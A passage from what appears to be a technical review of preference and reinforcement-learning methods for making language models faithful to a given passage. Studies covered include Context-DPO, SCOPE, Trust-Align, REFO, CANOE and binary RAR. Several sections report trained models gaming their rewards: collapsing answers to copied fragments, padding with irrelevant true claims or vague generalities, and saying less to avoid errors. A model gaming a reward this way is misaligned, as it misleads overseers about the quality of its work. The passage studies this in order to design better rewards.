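"Context blindness" overstates this result. The margin compares the model with its reference model, so an untrained model has a gain of exactly zero even if it uses captions very well. A gain near zero means that training didn't make the preference depend *more* on the caption than it did before. The image also stays in the prompt when the caption is removed, and it already shows which objects are present, so a model that relies on the image has little need for the caption. The argument about the loss still holds. DPO compares two answers to one fixed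 prompt, so nothing in the loss requires the preference to change when the evidence changes.

Their remedy, context-calibrated DPO, adds two terms. If x is the full prompt and x′ the prompt without the caption, the loss is

L = −log σ(m(x)) − λ₁ log σ(m(x) − m(x′)) − λ₂ log σ(m(x′)).

The middle term rewards a larger gain. Before weighting, it is 0.644 for margins of 1.0 and 0.9, and 0.371 for margins of 1.0 and 0.2. On its own, it would also reward the model for getting worse without the caption, so the last term keeps the chosen answer ahead in that case too.

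On Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, 16.1% of the original Qwen2-VL 2B's responses mentioned absent objects. DPO without captions reduced this to 6.0%, DPO with captions to 2.5%, and the calibrated loss to 1.6%. For a larger model, LLaVA 7B, switching from DPO with captions to the calibrated loss reduced the rate from 5.9% to 4.8%. Adding captions to the training data helped the small model more than changing the loss did, even though the gain from captions was near zero under ordinary DPO.

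The method needs changes before it can handle conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. In the image experiments, the chosen answer is right with or without the caption. With the altered Apollo passage, "1968" is the faithful answer, but without the passage the model should say "1969", and the last term of the loss would still train it to say "1968". Dropping that term might hurt performance, because without it the calibrated loss did no better than ordinary DPO with captions for LLaVA, and worse for Qwen2-VL (3.5% against 2.5%). A natural experiment would be to reverse the term for counterfactual passages, so that the model keeps its own answer when the passage is absent.

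Another comparison by Ko and colleagues also suggests caution, because a passage that contains the answer is more like their image than their caption. When they removed the image to create x′, the results on Object HalBench were still good, but on AMBER, a second test, 18.2% of responses contained errors, slightly more than the 17.5% for ordinary DPO with captions. Removing the caption instead gave 16.1%.

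Ko and colleagues tried the loss on a text-only model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, by removing the user's request itself. Its length-adjusted win rate in a comparison of general responses rose from 24.1% to 25.9%. The win rate measures how much a judge likes the responses, so the effect on faithfulness to a written passage remains untested. The gain itself would be easy to measure for any model trained on passages, since this requires only the two answers' probabilities with and without the passage, under the trained model and the reference model.

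## Controlled experiments with different kinds of preference pair

DPO teaches a model whatever separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Suppose the Apollo 11 passage gives the wrong year and the chosen answer is "The landing was in July 1968." If the rejected answer gives July 1969, training penalises answering from memory. If it gives July 1968 but adds that Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon, training penalises adding facts that aren't in the passage. If it says that the passage gives no date, training penalises needless abstention. A model may learn one of these lessons without the other two, so a study's results depend heavily on where its rejected answers come from.

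### The remembered answer as the rejected one

Bi and colleagues built ConFiQA to supply both training pairs and test questions. In their method, Context-DPO, the chosen answer follows the edited passage and the rejected answer follows the real facts. One item starts with two facts from the public database Wikidata: the film *Gully Boy* comes from India, and India's currency is the rupee. A program replaces India with the United States and looks up the new country's currency, the dollar. It also changes the country in GPT-4's description of the film, so the passage now presents *Gully Boy* as an American film in Hindi. The question asks for the currency of the film's country of origin.

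Bi and colleagues use a sentence template for each of 41 relations, such as "country of origin". They fill the templates with the edited facts to produce the chosen answer, which says that the film originated from the United States and that the currency there is the dollar. The rejected answer uses the same templates with the true facts, India and the rupee. The two answers therefore have nearly the same length and style.

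Single-fact pairs are even more alike. One chosen answer is "Kyiv is located in the continent of South America", and the rejected answer has "Europe" in place of "South America". The model gives the shared opening the same probability in both answers, so the opening cancels out of the DPO margin:

m = β log [π(South America) / π_ref(South America)] − β log [π(Europe) / π_ref(Europe)].

These pairs differ only in the unsupported words. Each probability in the loss is the probability of the name, given the passage, the question and the opening words. Only the name and the final full stop affect the loss, so the model can't lower it by changing its tone or writing more.

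The table shows the percentage of responses that follow the passage, first for single-fact questions and then for questions in which every fact is false. The results use the prompt that presents the passage as somebody's opinion, and SFT uses only the chosen answers.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 / 38.8 | 77.3 / 50.7 | 63.2 / 39.3 | 92.3 / 52.7 |
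| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 / 21.7 | 32.7 / 13.0 | 36.9 / 23.5 | 69.7 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 / 14.1 | 60.3 / 26.7 | 39.4 / 13.8 | 78.6 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 / 10.0 | 58.0 / 31.0 | 24.8 / 11.5 | 74.3 / 54.9 |

DPO did best everywhere, although for Llama 2 it beat the prompt by only two points when every fact was false. Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT can't teach a model the general aim of being faithful, but that comparison with a rejected answer can. The contrast may be overstated. SFT barely changed the scores of any of the four models, which is surprising after training on correct answers to the same kind of question. A learning rate too low for SFT would produce the same figures. ProbeRAG, which also trains partly on ordinary cross-entropy, made large gains on ConFiQA, though its attention loss and conflict markers may account for them.

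Bi and colleagues report relative gains of 35% to 280%, which correspond to dividing each increase by the starting score and averaging over the three parts of ConFiQA. In percentage points, Llama 2 7B gained 18 on average (from 48.6% to 66.4%), while Qwen2 7B gained 45 (from 18.6% to 63.5%) but still finished slightly below Llama 2. Qwen2's 280% is so high largely because of the questions with only false facts, where it gained 45 points from a starting score of 10.0%, a relative gain of 449%. The 78% reported for Llama 3 8B doesn't match the published scores, which give about 100%.

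The same program also produced both the training pairs and the ConFiQA test questions, and Bi and colleagues don't state how many pairs they used or how they kept them separate from the test questions. Their results on other datasets are therefore more informative. On Natural Questions with substituted names, the four models followed the passage in 51% to 61% of cases before training and 89% to 98% afterwards, compared with 78% to 87% for the best prompt. However, the scoring on this test is more lenient. For untrained Llama 3, the percentage of responses containing the substitute and the percentage containing the original name add up to 130%, so many responses must have contained both.

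A third test replaces the passage with an instruction, such as "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada", and asks a question that depends on it. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy rose from 54–67% to 71–74%. On TruthfulQA, which supplies no context, no score changed by more than 2.2 points.

### Rejected answers from a model that cannot see the input

Context-DPO needs questions with short answers and a database of facts, but a summary or a description of a table has no single name to swap. For these tasks, *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) generates rejected answers by having a second model interfere with the first as it writes.

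They begin by fine-tuning a model on half of a dataset in the ordinary way. For each input in the other half, they keep the human-written reference as the chosen answer. The rejected answer comes from two models that take turns at random. At each token, the fine-tuned model, which has the input, writes with probability 1 − α. With probability α, the original untuned model writes instead, and it has only the words written so far. If c is the input and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the earlier tokens, the next token comes from

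(1 − α) × p_tuned(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c) + α × p_untuned(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The result usually reads fluently because both models continue the same text, but some of its content comes from general knowledge or guesswork. DPO then starts from the fine-tuned model.

One input table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from December 1874. At α = 0, the output contains only these facts. At 0.1, it adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote. At 0.5, it describes him as a Democrat and the 7th governor, in office from 1974, and by 0.8 it is about a Japanese astronomer.

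Duong and colleagues varied only α, so this is the best controlled of these experiments on how rejected answers affect training. When α was low, both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely, and the trained model began to repeat itself. When α was high, the model could already distinguish the two answers, so it learned little and scored about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Values from 0.4 to 0.6 worked best.

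The failure at low α is a harmful case of likelihood displacement. At α = 0, the rejected answers are samples of the model's normal writing, and many of them are faithful, so penalising them makes the model less likely to write that way.

Duong and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. The scores below are for Llama 2 7B and are out of 100. The first two rows use an entailment score that counts both omissions and additions, and the rest use AlignScore, an entailment model trained to compare a summary with its source. Context-aware decoding needs no training and lowers the probability of words that the model would also write without the input. CLIFF is Cao and Wang's contrastive method, which Duong and colleagues adapted to the larger model.

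| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Context-aware decoding | CLIFF | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia tables) | 46.4 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 51.9 |
| WebNLG (database facts) | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| SAMSum (chat messages) | 80.7 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| XSum (BBC articles) | 56.3 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 65.1 |
| PubMed (medical studies) | 46.9 | 52.7 | 45.6 | 58.2 |

All methods used the same amount of human-written data. Duong and colleagues chose α by the same scores they report, though on separate validation data, and tuned the competing methods the same way. Five annotators also favored SCOPE when they compared descriptions of 125 ToTTo tables. They preferred SCOPE's description in 40.0% of cases and the other description in 15.2%, and had to declare a tie if both contained an error.

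On XSum, word overlap with the references fell from 34.9 to 27.6, and from 36.3 to 24.6 for Mistral 7B. Duong and colleagues regard the references as a poor guide, and many XSum references do contain unsupported claims. They also found that the SCOPE model tends to quote the article directly, which may raise the entailment scores.

However, SCOPE uses the same references as its chosen answers, which limits what it can achieve on XSum. Duong and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca's general instructions instead of XSum. That model's summaries of XSum articles had an AlignScore of 84.7 with ordinary training and 86.6 with SCOPE, both far above the XSum specialist's 65.1. SCOPE therefore seems to have repaired only part of the damage done by training on XSum. Its gains were also smaller for the general model, which had less damage to repair.

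### Mistakes that a fine-tuned model makes by itself

Interference from a second model produces many errors, but not necessarily the ones users encounter. The alternative is to collect the mistakes a model makes when it answers questions, which requires a way to recognise them.

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, did this for answers with citations. Their method, Trust-Align, starts with about 10,000 questions from three datasets that list the claims a good answer should contain. They paired each question with various mixtures of relevant and irrelevant documents, about 70,000 combinations in all. A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one of the listed claims. A Llama 2 7B model that they had fine-tuned on the three datasets then answered every combination, and 40,985 of its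 responses contained at least one of five errors:

| Error | Responses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong claims | 14,783 | 0.40 |
| Answering when the documents don't contain the answer | 13,067 | 0.50 |
| Redundant citations | 12,656 | 0.34 |
| Citations that don't support the statement | 9,592 | 0.26 |
| Refusing when the documents do contain the answer | 8,786 | 0.50 |

Song and colleagues scored each response by multiplying the severity of each error by its weight and adding up the results. A needless refusal scores at least 0.50, for example, while an answer whose only fault is that half its citations are redundant scores 0.17. They kept the worst-scoring half, about 19,000 responses, as rejected answers. For answerable questions, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer by joining the listed claims and their citations. For unanswerable questions, the chosen answer was a fixed apology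 saying that the search results don't contain the answer.

Including both kinds of refusal error matters. If the refusal were the chosen answer in every pair that had one, a model could lower the loss by refusing everything. The needless refusals provide thousands of candidate pairs in which the refusal is the *rejected* answer, so the model has to take the documents into account.

The results use Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores that measure whether the model refuses the right questions, how many of the expected claims it gives, and whether its citations support its statements. The second score counts only claims that the documents contain, so a model gets no credit for a correct fact that could only have come from its training. Models trained with Trust-Align beat the competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The models came from the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and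 Phi 3.5 families and had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

For Llama 3 8B, Song and colleagues report overall gains over FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite their sources, of 12.6 on ASQA, 36.0 on QAMPARI and 17.7 on ELI5. The overall score is the average of three parts. The refusal part improved by 23.9, 48.0 and 45.8, and the citation part by 22.1, 38.4 and 5.6. If these are percentage points, the third part, which measures how many of the expected claims the model gave, fell by about 8 on ASQA (3 × 12.6 − 23.9 − 22.1) and rose by about 22 on QAMPARI and 2 on ELI5. Across all the models, this third part improved in only two of nine cases on ASQA and five of nine on ELI5.

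Much of the gain therefore comes from knowing when to refuse. Refusing is often correct in the test sets, since 705 of the 1,000 QAMPARI questions have no answer in the documents. Song and colleagues argue that answering from memory can inflate a model's score for expected claims. That is possible, because a remembered claim earns credit if it is also in the documents, but the lower scores could equally reflect excessive caution.

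*RAG-HAT* (2024) also uses a model's own mistakes as rejected answers, but creates the chosen answers by repairing them. A detector finds the unsupported claims in a response, and a stronger model corrects them. If the response to the Apollo passage gives the date and the commander correctly and then mentions Aldrin's walk, the correction can delete the last claim and leave the rest unchanged. The chosen and rejected answers share most of their wording, as in Context-DPO, but the error is one a model really made. If the detector misses an error, the method produces no useful pair for it, and a false alarm may cause the stronger model to remove a claim that the passage supports.

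### Rejected answers from an earlier version of the model

A fixed set of mistakes becomes outdated as the model improves, so in *REFO*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collect new pairs during training. Each round uses 1,000 questions with passages from MS MARCO and has two steps. The first builds pairs as SSFO does, by having the model answer with and without the passage. In the second, the newly trained model and its predecessor both answer with the passage, and the new model's answer is the chosen one.

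Nothing guarantees that the new answer is better, so a detector called HHEM-2.1-Open scores how well the passage supports each answer. The training signal is

reward = score(chosen) − score(rejected).

This reward only determines which pairs to keep and doesn't enter the loss. The model then learns from those pairs with ordinary DPO, starting with the ones that have the largest difference in reward. The minimum difference rises over the rounds from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first step and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. If the new model's answer scores 0.9 and the old one's 0.7, the pair passes in the first round but not in the last. Training runs for up to five rounds, with the second step repeated at most twice in each.

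A variant, Att-REFO, gives more weight to pairs in which the model attended closely to the passage while writing the chosen answer. For each word, Wang and colleagues divide the average attention to a passage token by the sum of that average and the average attention to a token the model has already written. They average this ratio over the answer, divide it by the dataset mean, raise the result to a power k, and multiply β by the resulting number. With k = 3, a ratio 20% above the mean multiplies β by 1.73. With k = 7, the value they use for Qwen, it multiplies β by 3.58. At the start of training, the pair's gradient grows by the same factor.

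The table shows the percentage of responses containing the passage's answer before training, after REFO and after Att-REFO. The last column covers the ConFiQA questions in which every fact is false:

| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.5 / 90.1 / 88.2 | 73.6 / 80.2 / 79.3 | 33.7 / 74.0 / 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 / 84.8 / 87.6 | 54.2 / 58.7 / 57.8 | 40.2 / 43.2 / 50.4 |
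| Mistral 7B | 67.8 / 87.8 / 88.5 | 34.3 / 54.8 / 42.7 | 27.8 / 69.8 / 73.3 |

These gains are large, especially since none of the training data came from the test sets. Some of the gains may not come from the rounds of training, because Wang and colleagues say their starting model had already had some fine-tuning for faithfulness. SSFO's published results start from the same untrained scores on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap. On NQ-Swap, REFO scores 9 points higher than SSFO for Llama 3, but only about 1 point higher for Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

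The attention weighting is useful mainly for speed. Att-REFO improved faster in the early rounds, but its final score was higher in only five of the nine cells above.

Wang and colleagues' ConFiQA scores are not comparable with those of Bi and colleagues. On single-fact questions, untrained Llama 3 8B scores 81.9% in Wang and colleagues' study and 35.8% in Bi and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues accept any response that contains the planted answer, even if the response rejects it. For example, one response that Bi and colleagues print says that Tolkien wrote *The Silmarillion*, "not Hikaru Nakamura", the author named in the passage. It would pass under Wang and colleagues' rule because it contains the planted name. The prompts may also account for some of the difference.

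Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the second step, Llama 3 and Mistral improved more slowly and reached lower final scores. Removing the detector hurt Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but this experiment also removed the second step, so it can't isolate the value of filtering. Filtering gave disappointing results with Mistral, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because the model's early answers were poor and the threshold left too few pairs.

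### Wrong labels

All of these methods label pairs automatically, and each makes different mistakes. Bi and colleagues' program replaces names without regard to context. In one passage about *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, Dan Romer is now the composer, but there is still praise for "Williams' music" because the program missed the surname where it appeared alone. The answer "John Williams" is labeled stubborn even though the passage partly supports it. In the *Gully Boy* passage, "Set in the streets of Mumbai" has become "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", presumably because IN is the country code for India.

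Trust-Align can mislabel a question as unanswerable if the documents contain a good answer that isn't among the listed claims. The model's correct answer is then rejected in favor of an apology. In SCOPE, a rejected answer may happen to be faithful, and a reference may be unfaithful.

DPO tolerates a moderate number of random errors. Suppose that a fraction ε of the pairs have their answers the wrong way round and the model can't tell which ones. The average loss is then

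−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m),

which is lowest at m = log [(1 − ε) / ε]. With 10% of the pairs reversed, the best margin is 2.2, and with 30% it is 0.85. Training with perfect labels would keep widening the margin. The errors therefore weaken the preference, but they don't reverse it unless they affect more than half of the pairs.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they follow a pattern that the model can learn. If a detector scores copied wording too highly and so ranks most pairs of one kind in the wrong order, the model will learn to prefer the unsupported answers in those pairs. REFO's minimum score difference removes many pairs with close scores, where random errors are most common, but it doesn't remove pairs that the detector misranks by a wide margin.

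### Shortcuts through length and style

Even with correct labels, the model may learn the wrong difference. The authors of the two answers in a pair are often different:

| Method | Author of the chosen answer | Author of the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | Program with templates | Same program |
| SCOPE | Person | Mixture of two models |
| Trust-Align | GPT-4, or a fixed apology | Fine-tuned Llama 2 7B |
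| RAG-HAT | Stronger model correcting a response | Model that wrote the response |
| REFO | The model being trained | The same model without the passage, or its previous version |

DPO can easily lower its loss by learning differences in style, because the margin adds up the changes in log-probability over every token. With β = 0.1 and a chosen answer of 200 tokens, making each token about 5% more likely raises its log-probability by 0.05, the answer's total by 10 and the margin by 1. Raising the margin by the same amount through one correct name would require making that name about 22,000 times more likely. Learning to sound slightly more like GPT-4 throughout an answer can therefore lower the loss as much as learning to take a name from the document.

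In SCOPE's experiment at α = 0, the chosen and rejected answers differed mainly in authorship. A person wrote the chosen answer and the model wrote the rejected one, but both might be faithful. Training on these pairs damaged the model's writing. Trust-Align similarly pairs responses from GPT-4 with those from a smaller model, but it selects the responses with the worst errors, so its pairs should differ much more in faithfulness and citations. They still differ in style.

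Length bias is a particular risk when a detector chooses between two answers from the same model. The detector will tend to prefer the shorter answer, which has fewer chances to fail, so DPO may teach the model to say less. REFO's long answers on ELI5 show no clear sign of this, because their word overlap with the references rose for all three models. But overlap is only a rough check, and matching the pairs for length would be a better safeguard.

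Answers from a stronger model can show the trained model something it couldn't have written, such as a well-organised response with accurate citations. They can also contain facts that the stronger model remembered, so it helps that Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 the claims to use. The model's own answers avoid most differences in style and match the text it will produce in use, but, as with SSFO, training largely fails to penalise errors common to both answers. REFO's repeated rounds don't fully remove this limit, because they can only select the better of two answers the model can already write. To measure how much it matters which model writes the chosen answers, researchers could keep the questions and rejected answers fixed and train once with chosen answers from a stronger model and once with the model's own. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

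## Controlled experiments with a faithfulness reward

The answers in a preference pair were written before training, or at best before the latest round. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step and a scoring rule grades them. If the model starts to add a new kind of unsupported claim, the rule can penalize it in the next batch. But the model also gets many more chances to find answers that score well without being good, and this happened in most of the experiments with such rewards.

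### How GRPO uses the scores

Most recent studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and each one receives a reward r. The *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model answers the question about the year of the Apollo 11 landing four times, with the altered passage in the prompt. Two answers give 1968 and earn 1, and two give 1969 and earn 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. For a group of G answers, training then maximises

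(1/G) Σᵢ min[wᵢAᵢ, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here wᵢ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Raising w for answers with positive advantages and lowering it for the others increases the sum. The clip function limits w to a narrow range, so with ε = 0.2, making a good answer more than 20% more likely before the model writes new ones doesn't increase the sum further. The last term penalizes moving away from a frozen copy of the model, like the penalty Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO.

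Advantages depend only on differences in reward within a group. If all four answers copy the passage word for word and earn 1, every advantage is zero. The reward then doesn't discourage copying, and only the penalty term pulls the model back towards its old way of writing. A model can easily drift into copying every answer. For example, a group might contain two copied answers, one good paraphrase and one paraphrase with a mistake, which earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. The advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Copied answers always get a positive advantage in a group like this, but a paraphrase gets a large negative one if it contains a mistake.

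### Rewarding summaries that the article entails

Faithfulness rewards are older than today's chat models. The 2021 survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* describes a summariser from 2018 that was trained with the entailment score of its summary as the reward. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) applied reinforcement learning to T5 models that they had first fine-tuned on XSum in the ordinary way.

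In their method, an entailment model reads the article and the finished summary, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the article entails the summary. A second term rewards the summariser for staying close to its starting point, and a weight α balances the two:

reward = (1 − α) × entailment term + α × closeness term.

This work predates GRPO, so a second network estimated the expected reward, which GRPO estimates with the group's average. Roit and colleagues trained one version with α = 0.1 and a more conservative one with α = 0.2 and a lower sampling temperature. They also used the same entailment model to filter the training data for ordinary fine-tuning, keeping 60% of it. The table gives results for their largest model. For the human columns, three raters from a pool of eleven judged each of 100 summaries per method, and the figures are percentages of "yes" answers.

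| Training | Entailed, according to the model | Supported, according to people | Covers the main point, according to people | Words also in the article (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| Filtered data | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 69.2 | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 17.7 |

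The comparison with filtering is valuable because both methods use the same verifier. Filtering gained 4 points with the human raters, which is within the margin of error, while the reward gained 29. The reward also doesn't require reference summaries, only 23.6% of which the raters found fully supported, whereas SCOPE has to use the XSum references as its chosen answers.

The entailment model supplied both the reward and the scores in the first column, so those scores alone are weak evidence that the summaries became more faithful. Human ratings confirm a gain of about 30 points, but they put the final level of faithfulness much lower. After training, the entailment model passed nearly every summary, while people still found something unsupported in 43% of them. More training on this reward can't do much about those errors because the reward is already close to its maximum.

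The summaries also became shorter and took more of their words from the articles. Roit and colleagues had expected this risk and used the closeness term to guard against it. The summaries were probably better supported partly because they made fewer claims, but they evidently still conveyed the main point.

### CANOE: questions with known answers

Entailment models make mistakes, so *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, CANOE, that doesn't use one. CANOE trains the model on synthetic questions with short answers, which a program can check by comparing strings.

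The questions start from about 30,000 Wikidata facts, covering the same 41 relations that Bi and colleagues used for ConFiQA. GPT-4o writes a passage around each fact and a question about it. The 10,000 training examples are of four kinds:

- In 2,000 *straightforward* examples, the passage states the answer.
- In 2,000 *reasoning* examples, the model has to connect two to four facts.
- In 1,000 *inconsistent* examples, the context joins up to three passages in random order. The name is a little misleading, since the difficulty is mostly that some of the text is irrelevant.
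- In 5,000 *counterfactual* examples, which take all three of these forms, a similar but false name replaces the true answer.

Half of the examples are counterfactual so that the model can't earn its reward by memorising the true answers, which would be marked wrong on those examples.

For each question, the model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. If asked where Super Mario comes from, it might write "Super Mario originated from Japan" and then "Japan". The reward is the sum of three parts, each 0 or 1. One part is 1 if the short answer matches the expected answer exactly, and another is 1 if the output has the right format.

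The long answer has no fixed wording to match, so the program tests it indirectly. It replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the model the question again. If the model produces the right short answer, the long answer gets a reward of 1. A long answer such as "The passage discusses a well-known video game" would fail this test unless the model remembered the short answer. Remembering doesn't help on the counterfactual examples, because the name the model remembers is wrong there.

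A long answer earns the full reward if it contains the right fact, whatever else it contains. On the altered Apollo passage, "The landing was in July 1968, and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon" would earn the full reward, as would a copy of the whole passage. To prevent such copying, Si and colleagues tried an extra reward based on the length of the long answer, but it made no significant difference to performance.

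### What happens without the long answer

To find out which parts of the method matter, Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B several times, leaving out one part each time. When they left out a type of question, they replaced it with the same number of simpler questions, except that they replaced counterfactual examples with ordinary factual ones. They scored short answers by exact match and accuracy. For long answers, they used MiniCheck to check whether each answer was fully supported and GPT-4o to rate its quality.

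| Training | Exact match | Accuracy | Long answers supported | Quality of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| Plain GRPO, short answers only | 60.5 | 66.6 | not meaningful | 23.5 |
| CANOE | 67.7 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| CANOE without reasoning examples | 63.7 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| CANOE without inconsistent examples | 64.4 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| CANOE without counterfactual examples | 62.6 | 67.8 | 69.7 | 73.7 |

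Plain GRPO, with a reward only for the short answer, improved the short answers considerably but made the long ones much worse. The quality of the long answers fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5, compared with 79.7 with the full method. The model had learned to copy a phrase from the passage whatever the task. Asked for the type and definition of a dance, it wrote "Ballet". Asked to summarise an article about a struggling comedy venue, it wrote "Comedy clubs". Si and colleagues give no support score for this model because fragments this short contain no claims for MiniCheck to reject.

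The exact-match reward explains most of this. A full sentence that names ballet earns 0 and the single word earns 1, so within every group GRPO pushes the model towards fragments. The reward had taught the model to answer with a name, but not necessarily one copied from the source. In a simplification task, the source text that Si and colleagues print is about "Pokémon Red and Green", and the model's whole output was "Pocket Monsters Red and Green". "Pocket Monsters", the games' original title, isn't in that text, so the model seems to have supplied it from memory.

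The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the long-answer reward, because the plain version also had a different system prompt. Asking for a long answer and then a short one might have prevented much of the damage, even without rewarding the long one.

The lower rows suggest that counterfactual passages matter less than one might expect. Replacing all 5,000 of them removed 5 of the 31 points gained in exact match. Replacing only 1,000 inconsistent examples removed 3 points, and reduced support in the long answers by nearly as much. Most of the gain on short answers therefore comes from practice in finding the answer in a text and stating it briefly, and brevity particularly raises exact-match scores.

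The long answers are better evidence of faithfulness than the short ones, because MiniCheck, which measured their support, played no part in the reward. Their support rose by 8 points, far less than the scores on short answers. Ordinary SFT on the same 10,000 examples raised Llama 3 8B's average score across the study's eleven test datasets from 47.7 to only 50.9, compared with 70.3 for CANOE.

At the end of training, Llama 3 8B earned the format reward in 99.4% of cases, the short-answer reward in 70.3% and the long-answer reward in 66.1%. By then the format reward was almost always the same for the whole group, so it rarely affected the advantages. The other two rewards rose gradually and then levelled off, which Si and colleagues take as a sign that the model had not learned to exploit a loophole in the rewards. This is weak evidence, because a model can exploit a loophole on some questions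 and still fail on others.

### One point for an answer without errors

Most requests aren't questions with known answers, so Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a verifier to reward free-form answers. They trained Qwen3 models on real user requests, storing up to ten web pages for each in advance. During training, a search program picks the passages from those pages that are most relevant to each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, checks the answer for contradictions with them. The reward is 1 if the larger model finds none and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues call this reward *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, or binary RAR.

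The target here is truth, as judged against retrieved web pages. The model's input doesn't include these pages, so it has to produce the facts from its training or leave them out.

The main alternative is a graded reward, VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and measures the share that the evidence supports. Chen and colleagues also used VeriScore to choose the data for SFT and DPO. SFT used the highest-scoring of eight answers to each request, and DPO used the two with the largest score difference, if their lengths differed by less than 10%. They also trained a model with a reward from a language model that rated general quality. These are the results for Qwen3 8B. The first two columns are error rates, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses on general requests.

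| Training | Wrong claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

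SFT, DPO and the VeriScore reward all rely on the same signal, so these rows are nearly a fair comparison of training on fixed data with training on fresh answers. DPO reduced wrong claims by 8.5 points and reinforcement learning reduced them by 21.3. Chen and colleagues attribute DPO's smaller gain to the errors that remain in even the best stored answers, which the model keeps imitating after it has changed. The reward for general quality made long answers less accurate, because the judge gave more weight to detail than to errors. Correcting a factual mistake in one response raised its rating by only 0.1 out of 10.

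The large drop in wrong short answers partly reflects the fact that "I don't know" also earns 1, since nothing contradicts it.

### Why graded rewards were easier to exploit

The VeriScore model gained accuracy but lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues found that it had learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to replace specific details with generalities that are hard to get wrong. Both can raise the score. For example, a hypothetical answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80%. Adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 18 out of 20, or 90%, without correcting either error. Under binary RAR, the answer scores 0 with or without the padding, and only removing the errors raises its score.

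Binary RAR also differs from VeriScore in that it scores the whole answer at once and checks whether the evidence contradicts it, not whether the evidence supports it. Chen and colleagues tried mixing features of the two rewards, but none of these changes was enough alone. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cutoff at 50% left the model sensitive to style and less useful. When the reward was the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned whatever style the verifier rated highly.

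However, a model can also exploit a strict reward by saying less, because a short answer is more likely than a long one to be free of errors. When Chen and colleagues compared different strengths of the penalty β, the model wrote short, uninformative answers at 0.001. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. In the main experiment, the trained 8B model's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped incorrect ones.

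The finding that general abilities were preserved calls for some caution, because Chen and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general test. Graded rewards can also protect against the same tricks. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a version of the VeriScore reward with extra terms for detail and relevance, meant to keep the model from writing overly short answers.

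Adapting binary RAR to a given document would require changing what the verifier checks, as well as replacing the web pages with the document. If the altered Apollo passage were simply used as the only evidence, the answer 1969 would correctly earn 0, but the remark about Aldrin would still earn 1, because the passage doesn't contradict it. To reward faithfulness, the verifier would have to check whether the passage supports every claim, and verifiers make many mistakes at this, both accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. A yes-or-no reward for a long answer would then often be wrong, since one mistaken verdict on a single claim can decide it.

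### FaithRL: credit for supported steps

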